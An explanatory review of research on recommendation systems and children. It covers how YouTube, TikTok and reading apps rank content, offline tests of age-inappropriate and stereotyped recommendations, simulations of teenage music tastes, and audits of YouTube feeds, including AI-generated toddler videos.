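# Recommendation systems and children: the evidence on harm, reading and development

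## How recommendation systems choose what children read and watch

A recommendation system, or recommender, is software that selects and orders items such as videos, songs, stories, posts or products for a person, usually by predicting how they will respond to each one. Unlike a search engine, a recommender needs no query. In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) add that search results tend to vary much less from person to person, and they warn against treating recommenders and social media as the same thing. Most social media platforms use a recommender to choose posts, but a platform's effects on its users also depend on how it displays those posts, which controls it offers, and what people search for or share. This distinction is easy to miss in research on children, much of which measures hours on a screen or in an app, because an hour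 on YouTube may include many recommended videos or very few.

### Where children meet recommenders

Many children first encounter a recommender early, on a general video platform. In Pew Research Center's *How Parents Manage Screen Time for Kids*, a 2025 survey of American parents, 85% of those with a child aged 12 or under said that the child watches YouTube, and 51% said that the child watches it daily. Among parents of children under two, 62% said that the child watches YouTube, up from 45% in 2020. Children tend to start using TikTok, which is built around a feed (a continuing stream of recommended items that the user did not search for), when they are older. In the same survey, 37% of parents of 11- and 12-year-olds said that their child uses it, compared with 10% or fewer of parents of children under eight. In Britain, children aged 8 to 14 spent 49 minutes a day on YouTube, or 23%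 of their time online, according to *Children's Online Experiences* (2026), a report by the communications regulator, Ofcom. None of these figures separates recommended videos from those that a child or parent searched for.

YouTube and TikTok let users upload their own material, so their catalogues grow constantly and nobody curates them. Ungruh and Pera (2024), in *Ah, that's the great puzzle*, contrast them with streaming services such as Netflix and Disney+, which make or license what they show and attach maturity ratings assigned by people. Streaming services also recommend titles, but only from a catalogue that people have already checked.

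A kids' mode is a version of a service with a restricted catalogue or restricted features for children. On YouTube Kids, a parent picks a setting for ages 4 and under, 5 to 8, or 9 to 12. YouTube tells parents that automated systems fill these catalogues from the main site and that its staff cannot review every video. A recommender still chooses videos from the catalogue, using the child's watch and search history, and YouTube describes its picks as "selected by our algorithm without human review". Parents can instead approve videos themselves, in which case the child cannot search and the recommendations come only from the approved list. Recommendations may matter even more in a kids' mode because, as Ungruh and Pera point out, YouTube Kids restricts search as a standard option, which makes recommendations the main way for a child to find anything.

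Recommendation systems for reading are smaller. *Personalized Recommendations in EdTech* (Agrawal, Athey and colleagues, 2022) describes one built for Freadom, an app of short illustrated English stories for Indian children aged 3 to 12. School book-matching programmes do a similar job more slowly. They pair pupils with books by reading level, interests or both, and a teacher often makes the final choice.

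### One turn of the cycle

All these systems repeat the same cycle, although the school programmes are a partial exception. The software gathers candidate items, predicts how the person will respond to each, ranks them and displays the highest-ranked ones. It then records what the person does and uses that record in the next round of training.

Gathering candidates is a serious problem only when the catalogue is huge. YouTube has billions of videos, too many to score each time somebody opens the app, so a fast first stage cuts them down to a short list. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) gave an early public account of this arrangement, in which one neural network generates candidates and another ranks them. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer system, now in production at YouTube, that generates candidates with an adapted large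 language model. The system gives each video a short string of codes computed from its content, and the coding is trained so that videos people often watch together get similar codes. The model uses a viewer's watch history to predict the codes of videos likely to come next. Engineers train it on videos that users clicked on, sampled according to a hand-designed reward for each click. Freadom showed only about 2,200 stories in a given week, so its software could score every story a child had not yet opened, without a first stage.

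The operator then has to decide what counts as a response for the system to predict. The responses YouTube lists are clicks on recommended videos, time spent watching, likes and dislikes, and survey answers. It combines these with the viewer's subscriptions and history, and with location, language and time of day. Agrawal and colleagues used a simpler score, giving 1 to a story the child finished, 0.5 to one started but not finished, 0.3 to one whose description the child opened, and 0 to one skipped in favour of another. They left the score blank if the app had never shown the child the story, because the child had no chance to turn it down.

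Clicks and minutes spent reading or watching are measures of engagement, meaning use. A recommender orders items to maximise a quantity called the ranking objective, which is usually derived from such measures. The reason is partly commercial and partly practical, since data on clicks and minutes arrive immediately and in bulk, while data on vocabulary gains do not. Stray and colleagues make a related point in response to critics who list only what a recommender should avoid. A rule against false news does not determine which true news to put at the top, and a recommender must still rank it somehow.

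How much the ranking matters depends on how items are displayed. An item can appear on a home screen, in an "Up next" panel, or through autoplay, which starts the next video without any action by the viewer. In the Freadom app, children swiped along a row of 15 stories. The software logged their activity, including stories they didn't finish. If a child used that part of the app on two days without finishing any of the top three stories, the software treated this as dislike and removed all three. Using such implicit feedback means guessing at a preference the child hasn't stated. The child could equally have found the stories too hard or run out of time.

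Freadom recalculated its predictions once a week. Between recalculations, it replaced any story the child had started with the next in the ranking. Each new calculation used behaviour that earlier rankings had shaped. This is a problem for both researchers and engineers, because the log records children's responses to the items they saw and almost nothing about the items another system would have shown them.

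### Popularity and personal prediction

The simplest useful predictor is a popularity model. Let *i* stand for the child and *j* for the story (the wording of Agrawal and colleagues swaps the two in places). Then

predicted response = σ(β₀ + Ψᵢ + Γⱼ)

Here β₀ is a baseline, Ψᵢ measures how readily this child engages with stories in general, and Γⱼ measures how readily children in general engage with this story. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Since Ψᵢ is the same for every story, it raises or lowers all of a child's predictions without changing their order. Every child therefore gets the same ranking, apart from stories already read.

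Matrix factorisation adds a term that depends on the pairing:

predicted response = σ(β₀ + Ψᵢ + Γⱼ + Θᵢ · Λⱼ)

Θᵢ is a short list of numbers for the child, Λⱼ is a list of the same length for the story, and the dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. The fitting procedure learns these "latent vectors" from a table of recorded scores, with children in rows and stories in columns. It adjusts all the numbers to bring the predictions as close as possible to the scores, with a penalty on large values to keep it from fitting chance patterns. One of the numbers may end up tracking whether a story is funny or serious, but it isn't labelled. The method is a form of collaborative filtering, which predicts what one person will like from the behaviour of people with similar histories. Children who finish the same stories get similar vectors, so a story that one of them enjoyed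 ranks higher for the others.

An invented example shows what the extra term can do. A child has β₀ + Ψᵢ = −1 and the vector (0.5, 1.0). Story A is popular, with Γ = 0.8, but its vector is (−1.0, 0.0), so its latent product with the child's vector is −0.5. Story B is less popular, with Γ = 0.2, but its vector is (0.2, 0.8), so the product is 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9.

| | Popularity model | Predicted response | With the latent product | Predicted response |
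|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story A | −1 + 0.8 = −0.2 | 0.45 | −0.2 − 0.5 = −0.7 | 0.33 |
| Story B | −1 + 0.2 = −0.8 | 0.31 | −0.8 + 0.9 = 0.1 | 0.52 |

Ranking by popularity puts A first, while personalisation puts B first. Personalisation is worth switching to if children's tastes differ enough. If nearly all of them like the same stories, the latent products stay close to zero, and an editor's list or a popularity chart will do about as well as personalisation.

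The figure 0.52 forecasts only the engagement score. Story B may be too easy for this child, or she may have picked stories like it because the pictures load quickly. Agrawal and colleagues wanted to improve learning and used engagement as a proxy for it. They did not measure what the children learned or what they would otherwise have done with the time.

### Why children are a special case

Recommendation systems were developed using adult behaviour, and Ungruh and Pera doubt that they suit children, whose comprehension and interests are still developing and who differ widely from one another. A more basic problem is that the software often fails to identify a user as a child, or to identify which child is using it. Ofcom's *Children's User Age Wave 3* (2024), a survey of British social media users aged 8 to 17, estimated that 22% of those with a profile had a registered age of 18 or over.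 The share was 17% among 8- to 12-year-olds. Of the 8- to 12-year-olds who used the main YouTube site, 20% used somebody else's profile and 13% had no profile at all. These figures rely on children's own reports, and for a fifth of the sample the researchers had to estimate the registered age from how long the child had been on the site. Ofcom has since cancelled *Children's online 'user ages' Wave 5*, judging the method no longer feasible.

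When a father and a six-year-old share an account, the system models them as one user, which fits neither of them well. A false birth date turns off any protections that depend on age. YouTube Kids allows up to eight separate profiles, which helps families that set them up. The app also runs without anyone signing in.

Even when a child is using the right account, the system often has little data about them. In Freadom, only about 15% of users had 60 or more recorded interactions, the threshold that Agrawal and colleagues set for personal recommendations. Recommender engineers call this the cold-start problem. Keen readers soon build up a usable history, but reluctant readers, who might gain most from a well-chosen story, leave too little data for personal recommendations.

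Any history a system has of a child also goes out of date. *Toward Personalized Social Robots for Child Well-being* (2026), a paper on companion robots for children in hospital, treats a child's changing state as a standard recommender problem, alongside implicit feedback, histories that nobody can link from one visit to the next, and the bias that comes from a system learning only from its own past choices. A sick child's mood may change within an hour. Reading ability changes over months, but the problem is similar, because a record of what a child enjoyed at six is a poor guide to what she can manage at seven and a half.

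Executive function, the set of skills that includes resisting impulses, continues to mature throughout childhood. Another twenty minutes of watching is therefore weaker evidence of what a child wants on reflection than it would be for an adult, and it is not strong evidence even for adults. In Ofcom's 2026 report, 37% of children aged 8 to 17 said their own screen time was too high, and 55% of parents said the same of their child's.

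Adults make some of the choices that a recommender records as a child's. Parents choose settings and hand over the tablet, and teachers assign stories. In the Pew survey, 84% of parents whose 5- to 12-year-old watches YouTube said they sometimes watch along.

### Alleged harms and possible benefits

The most familiar criticism of recommenders is that they show children unsuitable content, such as violence, sexual material or encouragement to self-harm. When Ofcom asked 11- to 17-year-olds how they had come across harmful content, 35% named their personal feeds, more than any other route. But many of these children spend their time on feeds, so feeds could top the list even if they exposed children to no more harmful content per hour than other routes. A milder criticism is that recommenders promote low-quality content. eSafety's *Recommender systems and algorithms*, a position statement from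 the Australian online safety regulator, argues that a service funded by advertising has an incentive to increase time online, which can lead it to promote content for its engagement instead of its quality.

Prolonged use is a separate allegation, since children can spend too long watching even wholesome videos. In its risk assessment *Recommendation Systems in Social Media*, the American family-media organisation Common Sense Media likens checking a feed to playing a slot machine, where unpredictable rewards keep the player going. Children and parents who told Ofcom that they or their child spent longer online than planned blamed infinite scroll, autoplay and streaks. For Ofcom's *Exploring the relationship between persuasive design on online platforms* (2026), researchers interviewed 40 children aged 8 to 16, all chosen because they reported this problem, so the interviews can describe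 the experience but cannot show how common it is. None of these three features ranks content; autoplay, for example, would start the next video even if it had been chosen at random.

Time spent on feeds may replace time spent reading. Ofcom's *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026) reports that reading for pleasure was notably uncommon among the children its researchers spoke to, many of whom said they struggled to focus on longer texts or had little interest in them. This is consistent with feeds displacing reading, but equally consistent with these children never having read much and now having something else to do.

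The worry that recommendations narrow people's tastes has better experimental support, though not from studies of children. Agrawal and colleagues cite experiments on the music service Spotify in which personalised recommendations reduced the diversity of what people listened to. This could matter more for children, who are still finding out what there is to like, but the Spotify experiments cannot show whether it does.

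Ungruh and Pera focus mostly on subtler content, such as stereotypes, biased stories and misinformation. They argue that children take some of what they see on screen as a true picture of the world and model themselves on characters they admire, so repeatedly seeing stereotyped roles could shape their beliefs about gender or about other groups. Age classifications such as the PG-13 film rating would not catch this, because they are based mainly on violence, swearing and sex. Ungruh and Pera want researchers to specify a group of children, a type of recommender and a harm before asking whether the harm occurs. One such case is misinformation in recommended books for three- to five-year-olds. The answer may be different for films, which young children follow more easily. The proposal is sensible, and it also explains why sweeping claims about recommendation algorithms are hard to defend. However,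 this is a position paper that does not measure what any system recommended to any child, and it describes the actual effects as largely unexplored.

The same mechanisms may also benefit children. A recommender can narrow down a catalogue too big to browse, suggest a book at the right level of difficulty, and find a story about beetles for the one child in the class who wants it. An editor choosing for a whole year group would reasonably overlook that child's interest. eSafety and Common Sense Media both acknowledge that people find new interests through recommendations.

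### From ranking to development

Every one of these claims, good or bad, relies on a causal chain:

ranking → exposure → behaviour → development

The claim that a recommendation system affects a child's development depends on three effects. The ranking must change what the child sees, what the child sees must change what the child does, and what the child does, repeated over months or years, must change how the child reads, thinks or feels. Each effect needs its own evidence, including a comparison with what the child would have seen or done otherwise.

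A recommender's effect on what children are exposed to has to be judged against another way of filling the same screen, such as a popularity chart, an editor's list, the newest items first, or the child's own searches. If researchers find violent clips in a feed, they know the recommender served them, but they need a second measurement to tell whether it served more of them than a plain list of popular videos would have.

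A recommender's effect on a child's behaviour is the difference between what the child does and what the same child would have done with different items, or with the same items and no autoplay. If a girl finishes the story at the top of her row but would have looked for it anyway, the recommender has had no effect on her, however well it predicted her choice. The logs of a live service look the same whether the recommender influenced her choice or only predicted it.

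Effects on development are the hardest to establish because they depend on what the child would otherwise be doing, which varies from home to home. Forty minutes of recommended cartoons may replace a bedtime story in one family and forty minutes of broadcast cartoons in another. Families also differ in ways that affect both viewing and development, a problem researchers call confounding. Low income, for instance, may go with more screen time and, for other reasons, with weaker reading, so the two would be linked even if screens had no effect. Causation can also run the other way. A child who finds reading difficult may turn to videos for that reason, and a recommender that learns from the viewing will then offer more of them.

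## Tests on stored ratings and in simulation

The step from ranking to exposure is the easiest part of that chain to study because researchers don't need to involve children. They run a recommendation algorithm on stored records of what people watched, read or listened to, then inspect the resulting lists, a method called offline evaluation. Ungruh (2025) favours it in *Are Recommender Systems Serving Children?*, partly on ethical grounds, since a test on stored data can reveal unsuitable recommendations without showing them to anyone. Children are also hard to recruit as test users, and few public data sets include them. Much of the recent work comes from one group at Delft University of Technology, whose studies share data sets and methods.

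### Hiding part of a history

To test an algorithm on stored ratings, researchers start with a table of users and the items each one liked. They hide part of every user's history, perhaps a fifth of it, and train the algorithm on the rest. The algorithm then recommends a list of items to each user, and the researchers check how many of the hidden items appear on it and how high up. Some studies hide items at random, but hiding the latest months is more realistic because a working recommender has to predict future choices from past ones.

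The usual score is nDCG, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain. Each hidden item on the list earns a credit of 1/log₂(position + 1), which is 1 for first place, 0.63 for second, 0.5 for third and 0.43 for fourth. Dividing the total by the highest possible total gives a score between 0 and 1. Suppose a boy has three hidden films, and the list puts one first and another fourth but leaves out the other. The list gets 1.43 out of a possible 2.13, so its nDCG is 0.67.

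A high score on stored ratings means that the algorithm predicted what a child chose anyway. The test counts a recommendation as wrong if the child never came across the film, even if the child would have loved it. It counts a film the child liked as correct, even if the parents would rather the child had not seen it.

### Children's tastes and everybody else's

Adults supply most of the data in these tests. MovieLens-1M, which recommender researchers have used for two decades, contains a million film ratings. People aged 18 to 49 gave about 85% of them, and under-18s gave 2.8%. An algorithm trained on such data might learn what adults like and recommend it to children.

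*The Impact of Mainstream-Driven Algorithms on Recommendations for Children* (Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera, 2025) looked for this effect in listening records from Last.fm, a site that logs the music its users play. After that data set stopped being publicly available, *Impacts of Mainstream-Driven Algorithms on Recommendations for Children Across Domains* (Ungruh, Bellogín and colleagues, 2025) repeated the work with other Last.fm records, MovieLens, and data from Book-Crossing, a site for readers.

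Both studies first worked out the average mix of genres for each age group. They then measured the distance between mixes with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two mixes are identical and rises as they differ. In the later study, the distance between children and the adult majority was 0.006 for music, 0.013 for films and 0.071 for books. Younger film viewers watched more comedies and children's films and fewer dramas. Books in the Children genre made up far more of young users' reading than of adults'. The average 16-year-old's mix of books was closer to the adult majority's than to the average 12-year-old's.

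The film result depends somewhat on the statistical method. The earlier study ran one overall test on MovieLens and found no significant difference between children's genres and adults'. The later study tested the same ratings genre by genre, with methods that assume less about the data, and found significant differences in 15 of the 18 genres. Both studies found the same small distance, 0.013.

Ungruh and colleagues then trained several algorithms and scored lists of 50 recommendations. The table gives the nDCG for one of them, iALS, a form of matrix factorisation.

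| | Children | Adult majority | Children, after training on children's data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 0.292 | 0.322 | 0.197 |
| Music | 0.038 | 0.030 | 0.033 |
| Books | 0.106 | 0.080 | 0.034 |

Scores in different rows are not comparable, because finding the right song among 97,000 is much harder than finding the right film among 2,800. Within each row, children got worse film recommendations than adults but better music recommendations. The difference for books was not statistically significant.

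Popularity probably explains the contrast between films and music. Algorithms of this kind tend to recommend items that many people have already chosen, and young listeners liked popular songs. They also repeated songs more than adults did. The average child in the Last.fm data played about 6,300 tracks a year but only 1,240 different ones, while the adult majority played 4,800 tracks and 1,460 different ones. Children preferred less popular films, so the same tendency worked against them. The explanation fits books less well. Children also chose less popular books, yet this did not reduce their nDCG, although the genres recommended to them matched their past reading less closely than adults' did.

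Training a separate recommender on children's data alone made iALS less accurate for children in all three domains, as the last column shows, and did the same to a graph-based algorithm called RP³β. In the earlier study, though, iALS had kept its accuracy under the same treatment. Ungruh and colleagues suggest that children's tastes may vary so much that an algorithm needs adults' data to predict them, or that the algorithm may have too little data, since removing the adults from MovieLens leaves 218 users out of nearly 6,000. Training on an equally small group of mixed ages would help to distinguish the two explanations. Only the popularity chart improved when it was limited to children's data. A chart of films popular with children scored 0.152 for children, against 0.129 for a chart of films popular with everyone.

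Judged on accuracy alone, the recommenders in these tests serve children reasonably well, even though children are a small minority in the data.

### Films and anime above a child's age

A list of recommendations can suit a child's taste and still consist largely of films for adults. Ungruh, Bellogín and colleagues (2026), in *When Preference Is Not Enough*, therefore compared recommendations with films' age classifications, or audience labels, using two measures. Audience label exceedance is the share of a user's recommendations whose label is above the user's age. If 10 of a 14-year-old's 25 recommendations are for people of 17 and over, exceedance is 40%. Audience label difference is a label's share of the user's recommendations minus its share of the user's history. If a girl's history is 20% R-rated and her recommendations are 35% R-rated, the difference for that label is +15 percentage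 points, which means the algorithm has amplified it.

The data came from MovieLens-1M, which has 222 users under 18, and from MyAnimeList, a site where people log the Japanese animation they have watched. Of the 39,377 MyAnimeList users in the test, 16.5% were under 18. The researchers trained eight algorithms (a popularity chart and seven personalised methods) and had each produce 25 recommendations per user. They counted three labels as high-maturity: R (17 and over), R+ or NC-17 (adults only) and Rx (pornographic). None of the algorithms had information about labels or ages, so the test describes a service without filtering.

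High-maturity titles made up 42 to 45% of children's recommendation lists on MovieLens and 32 to 48% on MyAnimeList, with younger teenagers towards the lower end. For a typical 16-year-old on MyAnimeList, 11 of the 25 recommended titles were rated above the user's age. The algorithms' scores on nDCG, a measure of ranking quality, did not reveal this problem. On MyAnimeList, they scored highest for users aged 15 to 17, even though many of the titles recommended to this group were too old for them.

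A good part of this comes from the catalogues. The next table compares the share of high-maturity titles in the children's lists with three other shares. The first two of those three were calculated by adding up the label counts that Ungruh and colleagues give.

| High-maturity share of | MovieLens-1M | MyAnimeList |
|---|---|---|
| The catalogue | 44% | 28% |
| All users' recorded choices | 45% | 38% |
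| Children's own histories | 38% | 31% at age 13, 39% at age 17 |
| Children's recommendations | 42–45% | 32–48% |

A random selection of 25 MovieLens films would include about 11 high-maturity titles, which is also about how many the algorithms recommended to children. The popularity chart scored in the same narrow range as the personalised methods. The high exceedance on this data set is therefore not evidence that personalised ranking shows children more adult material than other ways of choosing films would. It mostly reflects the catalogue, in which 43% of the films are rated R.

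On MyAnimeList, by contrast, a random list would hold about seven high-maturity titles, so the 16-year-old's 11 are well above chance. The mix of titles also differed. A random list would be about 13% R-rated and 16% adults-only or pornographic, whereas lists from SLIM, one of the personalised algorithms, were about 30% R-rated and 5 to 10% R+, with almost no pornography (under 0.1%, against 5.5% of the catalogue). Popularity again seems to be the reason. R-rated series make up 13% of the MyAnimeList catalogue but 27% of what its users watched and liked, and an algorithm that learns from those choices will recommend such series often.

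Comparing recommendations with a child's own history shows whether the algorithm pushed the child beyond what he or she was already watching. On both MovieLens and MyAnimeList it did, at least for R-rated titles. High-maturity titles made up 38% of children's histories on MovieLens, and their share of the recommendations was 4 to 7 percentage points higher. To look at single labels, Ungruh and colleagues used UserKNN, a simple form of collaborative filtering. On MovieLens it amplified R-rated films for every age group, especially children, who were also the only group to get fewer PG films than they had watched before. On MyAnimeList, R was the only label whose share rose, and it rose about equally at every age.

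Some of the MovieLens shift could arise because recommendation lists normally leave out films the user has already rated. A child who has already rated many of the well-known family films has fewer left to be recommended, which would lower the share of PG titles even if the system did not favour adult films. The child would still be recommended the R-rated films on the list.

UserKNN recommended at least one high-maturity title to each of the 174 children on MyAnimeList who had none in their histories. A random list of 25 titles from the catalogue would avoid such titles only about once in 4,000 tries, so the average share of R-rated recommendations is more informative. It was 26.4% for these children, compared with 34.6% for children who had watched high-maturity titles before. The lower share was still about the rate at which users of the site as a whole watched R-rated anime, and twice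 the rate in the catalogue. Where UserKNN had little data on these children's tastes, it recommended what was popular among other users rather than amplifying an existing habit.

Audience labels are crude, as Ungruh and colleagues acknowledge. Under their rules, if 30% of a 16-year-old MyAnimeList user's recommendations are R-rated, that entire 30% counts as too old for the user, but none of it does once the user turns 17. American cinemas admit younger teenagers to R-rated films with a parent. Exceedance measures a mismatch between a list and a label, and how much that mismatch matters depends on the film and the child.

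### Stereotypes in recommended films and books

Age labels give little information about how a film portrays girls or foreigners. In *Mirror, Mirror*, Ungruh, Al Nahadi and Pera (2025) looked for stereotypes of gender, race and religion in top-10 lists that a wide range of algorithms produced from MovieLens and from Goodreads, a book-review site. Every algorithm often recommended stereotypical items. Gender stereotypes were the most common and appeared in almost every list.

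The catalogue matters here too, because if a quarter of all titles contained a gender stereotype, 94% of random lists of ten would include at least one. Stereotypes could therefore appear in "almost every list" even if the algorithms added none. Ungruh and colleagues also found no algorithm that consistently recommended more stereotypical items than the others, which is what one would expect if the stereotypes came mainly from the films and books themselves. This is not settled, however, because an earlier master's thesis on the same two sources, *Exploring Children's Exposure to Stereotypes via Recommender Systems* (Al Nahadi, 2023), concluded that certain content-based and deep-learning algorithms did tend towards stereotypical items.

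Al Nahadi used three automatic detectors, built with machine learning and large language models, to identify stereotypes. Such detectors can flag a great deal. Ungruh describes a related study of song lyrics in which almost every lyric contained some expression that could be unsuitable for certain children. A test that flags nearly everything cannot help anyone choose between two recommenders or two songs. The Goodreads data also do not record users' ages, so these lists could reach a child but cannot be tied to actual children.

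### Simulating years of listening

Each of these tests uses a single snapshot, so none can show how a child's choices and the recommender affect each other over several years. Researchers often simulate this feedback instead. A formula called a choice model picks items from the recommendations in place of the user, the picks go into the training data, and the cycle repeats. Studies of adults have used these simulations to argue that recommenders make people's tastes more alike or amplify bias.

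Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera (2025), in *From Previous Plays to Long-Term Tastes*, tested whether a simulated child behaves like a real one, using five years of real listening data from 1,262 Last.fm users aged 12 to 25 at the start. They trained the recommender on the first six months of listening and used the next six months to fit the choice model to each person. They then simulated the following four years in weekly rounds, with ten recommended artists per round.

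Their choice model comes from research on human memory. It gives each genre a strength for each user:

strength = t₁⁻ᵈ + t₂⁻ᵈ + … + tₙ⁻ᵈ

Each *t* is the number of hours since one of the user's *n* past choices in that genre, and *d* sets how fast old choices fade. Suppose a listener chose rock ten times 1,000 hours ago and jazz once, 10 hours ago. When *d* is 0.3, rock has a strength of 1.26 and jazz 0.50, so the genre chosen more often is stronger. Raising *d* to 0.8 cuts rock to 0.04 and jazz to 0.16, which puts the more recent choice ahead. The researchers tried six values between 0.3 and 0.8 and, for each user, kept the one that best reproduced their real listening. Each value was the best fit for at least a tenth of the users.

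Even with this tailoring, the simulation soon diverged from the teenagers' real listening. The researchers scored the match between simulated and real genres on a scale where 1 means an identical mix. For listeners who were 13 at the start, the match was 0.684 after four weeks, 0.578 after a year and 0.497 by the age of 17. Alternative music, for example, accounted for 17.1% of the artists these teenagers really took up in the first month, 15.7% a year later and 12.9% at 17, but its share stayed between 21% and 24% in the simulation. The real teenagers took up 13.9 new artists in the first four weeks and 7.8 in four weeks a year later, while the simulated ones took up nearly 19 both times.

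The researchers had expected children to be the difficulty, and they were right in one respect. Younger listeners moved further from their starting tastes, a pattern the simulation missed. But the simulation's match with real listening declined at much the same pace for 22-year-olds as for 13-year-olds, so the fault lies in the method as well as in the changeability of children. With one of the two algorithms tested, the simulated listeners moved almost as far from their starting tastes, on average, as the real ones did, but in a different direction.

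Part of the reason must be that simulated listeners could choose only what the recommender offered, while real teenagers also hear music from friends and follow fashions. A more elaborate choice model might do better. For now, when a simulation forecasts that a child's tastes will narrow over four years, the result may come from the assumption that tastes don't change.

### The children in the data

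MovieLens-1M dates from 2000, the Book-Crossing data from the middle of that decade, and the anime records from 2015. The simulated listening ended in 2016. All of them predate the short-video feeds that now take up so much of children's time online, and none covers small children choosing cartoons on a tablet. The book and music studies left out anyone under 12, and the anime study anyone under 13. MovieLens puts all minors into one "Under 18" group, so researchers cannot tell a 10-year-old from a 17-year-old. Among the minors on MyAnimeList, nearly three-quarters were 16 or 17, and only 138 of about 6,500 were 13. Users declared their own ages, so a child who claimed to be 20 counts as an adult.

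Preparing the data removes still more children. Researchers usually drop the users and items with the fewest ratings, because algorithms have too little data to handle them well (the cold-start problem). Book-Crossing had roughly 2,500 children before this step and 266 after it. The remaining children were presumably keen readers, so findings about how well algorithms serve them may not apply to children who rarely read.

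The tests also used textbook algorithms trained on ratings and play counts. Children use commercial feeds, which learn from watch time and many other signals and may apply age filters that the tests left out. A live service could show children more adult material than these lists did, or far less. No child saw the lists, so the tests cannot establish whether an R-rated series harms a 15-year-old.

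## Audits of live platforms with test accounts

YouTube and TikTok keep their algorithms private, so outsiders cannot run them on stored ratings. Outsiders can instead audit the live service by using it under set conditions and recording what it recommends. Most audits use test accounts, in which researchers pose as a user, such as a 13-year-old. Computer scientists call these accounts sock puppets, and some charities call them avatars. As with stored data, no child has to see the recommendations, and researchers can change one condition, such as the user's stated age, while holding the others fixed.

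### How researchers build an audit

Choosing the test account's age is difficult because so many children register with a false birth date. An account registered as 13 shows what a company does for 13-year-olds, but a 15-year-old who gave a false birth date may see something closer to what an account registered as 24 is shown. Some auditors avoid choosing an age by browsing YouTube without logging in.

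The researchers then choose the searches or videos that start the session, called seeds, and a rule for what to do next. The simplest rule is a random walk, in which the account plays a video, then plays one of the recommended videos at random, and repeats this for a fixed number of steps. This samples what is on offer, but children don't choose videos at random. Researchers can instead simulate an interest by watching certain videos for longer, liking them or following the people who post them. A feed such as TikTok's uses these signals to choose what to recommend. But the researchers have to decide what their imaginary child likes, and the results depend heavily on that decision.

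Finally, people label each recommendation according to a written definition. Usually more than one person labels the same items so that the team can check whether they agree. A count of violent videos will be far higher if the definition includes cartoon swords than if it covers only real injuries.

### Early audits of YouTube

In the 2017 scandal known as Elsagate, thousands of videos on YouTube and YouTube Kids used characters such as Peppa Pig and Elsa from *Frozen* to disguise violence, sexual themes and drug use. Papadamou and colleagues (2020) later measured how easily a toddler might reach such material. They started from searches such as "Peppa Pig", followed recommendations for ten steps, and estimated a 3.5% chance of encountering an inappropriate video.

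Later researchers have described that result in opposite ways. Yesilada and Lewandowsky (2022), in *Systematic review*, a survey of 23 studies of YouTube's recommender, cite it as evidence that young children are likely to encounter disturbing videos. Radesky, Bridgewater and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Content Recommendations on a Video-Sharing Platform Used by Children*, call the figure relatively low. Both descriptions are defensible because even a low risk per session adds up. If each ten-step session had an independent 3.5% chance of leading to such a video, a child with one session a day would have about a two-in-three chance of encountering at least one in a month.

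The review covers three other studies of child safety. Kaiser and Rauchfleisch (2019) mapped recommendations as a network and found the most inappropriate content ten clicks away. Kaushal and colleagues (2016) found that recommendations rarely led from safe videos to unsafe ones but often led from one unsafe video to another. Stöcker and Preuss (2020) simulated viewers and concluded that unsuitable recommendations were a side effect of a system designed for other purposes, and that autoplay was particularly at fault. All four studies found that a child can reach unsafe videos through recommendations, but their findings differ on how likely this is. Only four of the 23 studies in the review allowed for personalisation, so most of this early work describes the recommendations YouTube makes without information about the viewer.

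### YouTube recommendations for schoolchildren

YouTube labels videos made for young children, such as nursery rhymes, and can filter them. Older children often want gaming videos, influencers and jokes, most of which have no such label. Radesky and colleagues therefore chose 12 searches popular with 6- to 11-year-olds, including "Minecraft", "Roblox", "MrBeast" and "memes". In January 2022 they entered each one on a new laptop, without logging in, and played the first result. They then clicked on one of the 12 recommended videos at random and repeated this until they had 20 screens of recommendations per search. This gave them 2,880 thumbnails, the small still pictures that advertise each video, which trained students coded for six features.

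| Feature of the thumbnail | Mild or implied | Clear |
|---|---|---|
| Drama and intrigue | 55.8% | 35.8% |
| Visual loudness (glaring colours, large text, extreme faces) | 46.9% | 32.2% |
| Lavish excess and wish fulfilment | 29.9% | 14.8% |
| Creepy, bizarre or disturbing images | 29.2% | 15.3% |
| Violence, peril or pranks | 30.9% | 9.7% |
| Gender stereotypes, including sexualised bodies | 13.4% | 4.8% |

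The two columns for violence, peril and pranks add up to 40.6% of thumbnails, but three-quarters of those were mild cases. The definition includes weapons and lava, and the one for creepy images includes skeletons, all of which are common in Minecraft. The students also judged the thumbnails without watching the videos, and people who make thumbnails exaggerate to win clicks. Even so, nearly one in ten thumbnails clearly showed violence, peril or pranks, on screens that followed searches typical of an eight-year-old.

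Radesky and colleagues did not find the "rabbit hole" they expected, in which such images would become more common as they followed the recommendations. Over the 20 screens, only visual loudness increased, and only slightly, while gender stereotypes became less common. The researchers suggest that the levels may have been too high at the start to rise much, and that random clicking may have hidden an effect that a child drawn to horror would experience. They had considered always clicking on the most eye-catching thumbnail, but there were so many that they could not agree on a rule for picking one.

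The share of violent thumbnails was about the same after 19 further rounds of recommendations as it was at the start, which is useful evidence on the effect of repeated recommendations. But the first screen was already a page of recommendations, and the study did not code the search results or a list of popular videos for comparison. Its results therefore cannot show whether the recommender showed children more of this material than they would have found without it.

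### AI-made videos for small children

Many of the newer complaints about YouTube concern videos made cheaply with generative AI. For a February 2026 investigation, reporters at *The New York Times* reviewed more than 1,000 videos that YouTube recommended to young children. The investigation also ran in The Star as *How AI-generated videos are distorting your child's YouTube feed*. The reporters played videos from popular children's channels such as CoComelon, Bluey and Ms Rachel, then scrolled through the recommended Shorts, YouTube's brief vertical videos, for 15 minutes at a time. Many of the AI-made clips came from channels that claimed to teach toddlers the alphabet or animal names. One clip showed a horse with two arms and four legs hatching from an egg.

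In one 15-minute session that followed a CoComelon video of "Wheels on the Bus", more than 40% of the videos appeared to contain AI-generated visuals. The article gives no percentage for the other sessions. The reporters identified AI using YouTube's labels, visible errors and detection software. This approach is reasonable but could miss well-made clips or flag ordinary animation.

After the reporters sent YouTube their examples, it suspended five channels from its revenue-sharing programme, which also bars them from YouTube Kids, and removed three hyperrealistic videos from the Kids app. A spokesman said creators must disclose their use of AI when a viewer could mistake the result for a real person, place or event. This rule does not cover animation, which is what most toddlers watch.

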